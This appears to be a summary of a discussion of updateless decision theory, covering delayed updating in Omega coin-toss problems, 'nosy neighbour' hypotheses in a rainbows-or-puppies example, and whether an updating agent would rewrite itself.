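Demski also considers agents that eventually update on everything, but only after a delay. Suppose an agent always chooses the policy that looks best according to the beliefs it held ten weeks ago. If Omega keeps returning because of the same coin toss, the agent pays for about ten weeks, losing $1,000 in total, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent always pays, because its beliefs from ten weeks ago don't include the result of the latest toss.

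This agent can learn that it doesn't live in Lizard World. But after ten weeks it loses the benefit of not knowing the old toss, so it would still pay to avoid learning the result. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires such a delay, and uses the idea mainly to show that UDT can conflict with learning. He also suggests, though he hasn't worked out the idea, that the agent's hypotheses about the world could bargain over its policy. The agent might then pay a few times, but not forever, for the sake of a hypothesis that benefits from Omega's game.

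One objection to any such compromise is that a UDT agent ignores the evidence in front of it only when it has a good reason, such as Omega's prize. Demski replies that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good, and we don't know exactly which prior we should use. He imagines designers who have narrowed the right prior down to two candidates and expect their AI system to work out which is correct. They would want it to act on the answer rather than average the two forever.

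Slepnev answered that ordinary UDT can do this, because a policy can depend on what the agent finds out. Demski agreed that it often can, and described a machine that must learn whether its designers value rainbows or puppies. Each is equally likely. Rainbows are easier to make, so filling the world with them is worth 100 if the designers value rainbows, while filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The machine's best policy is to find out and make the right one. But some hypotheses are what he calls "nosy neighbours". If the designers value rainbows, for example, they may also value them in the possible world where they value puppies. The following table assumes that under both hypotheses they care equally about the two worlds:

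| Policy | Designers care only about their own world | Designers care about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Find out and make what they value | 95 | 95 |
| Find out and make the other | 0 | 95 |

With nosy neighbours, the machine makes rainbows whatever it learns about its designers. Slepnev questioned whether such hypotheses make sense. Demski thinks some of them do, since people can care about what happens in other possible worlds, but his argument doesn't depend on this. He thinks any prior broad enough to learn from will contain some nonsense, and that the agent can't get rid of it without updating.

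Another objection is that any agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski points out that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged either. A commenter doubted that it would, because a person's decision about how to program an AI system is probably linked to other people's decisions, while the system's own decision a thousand years later may be linked mainly to those of other advanced machines. The person might not want the system to act on links they don't share. Demski thinks a proof would have to assume that the two decisions have the same links, which the commenter considers a very big assumption.
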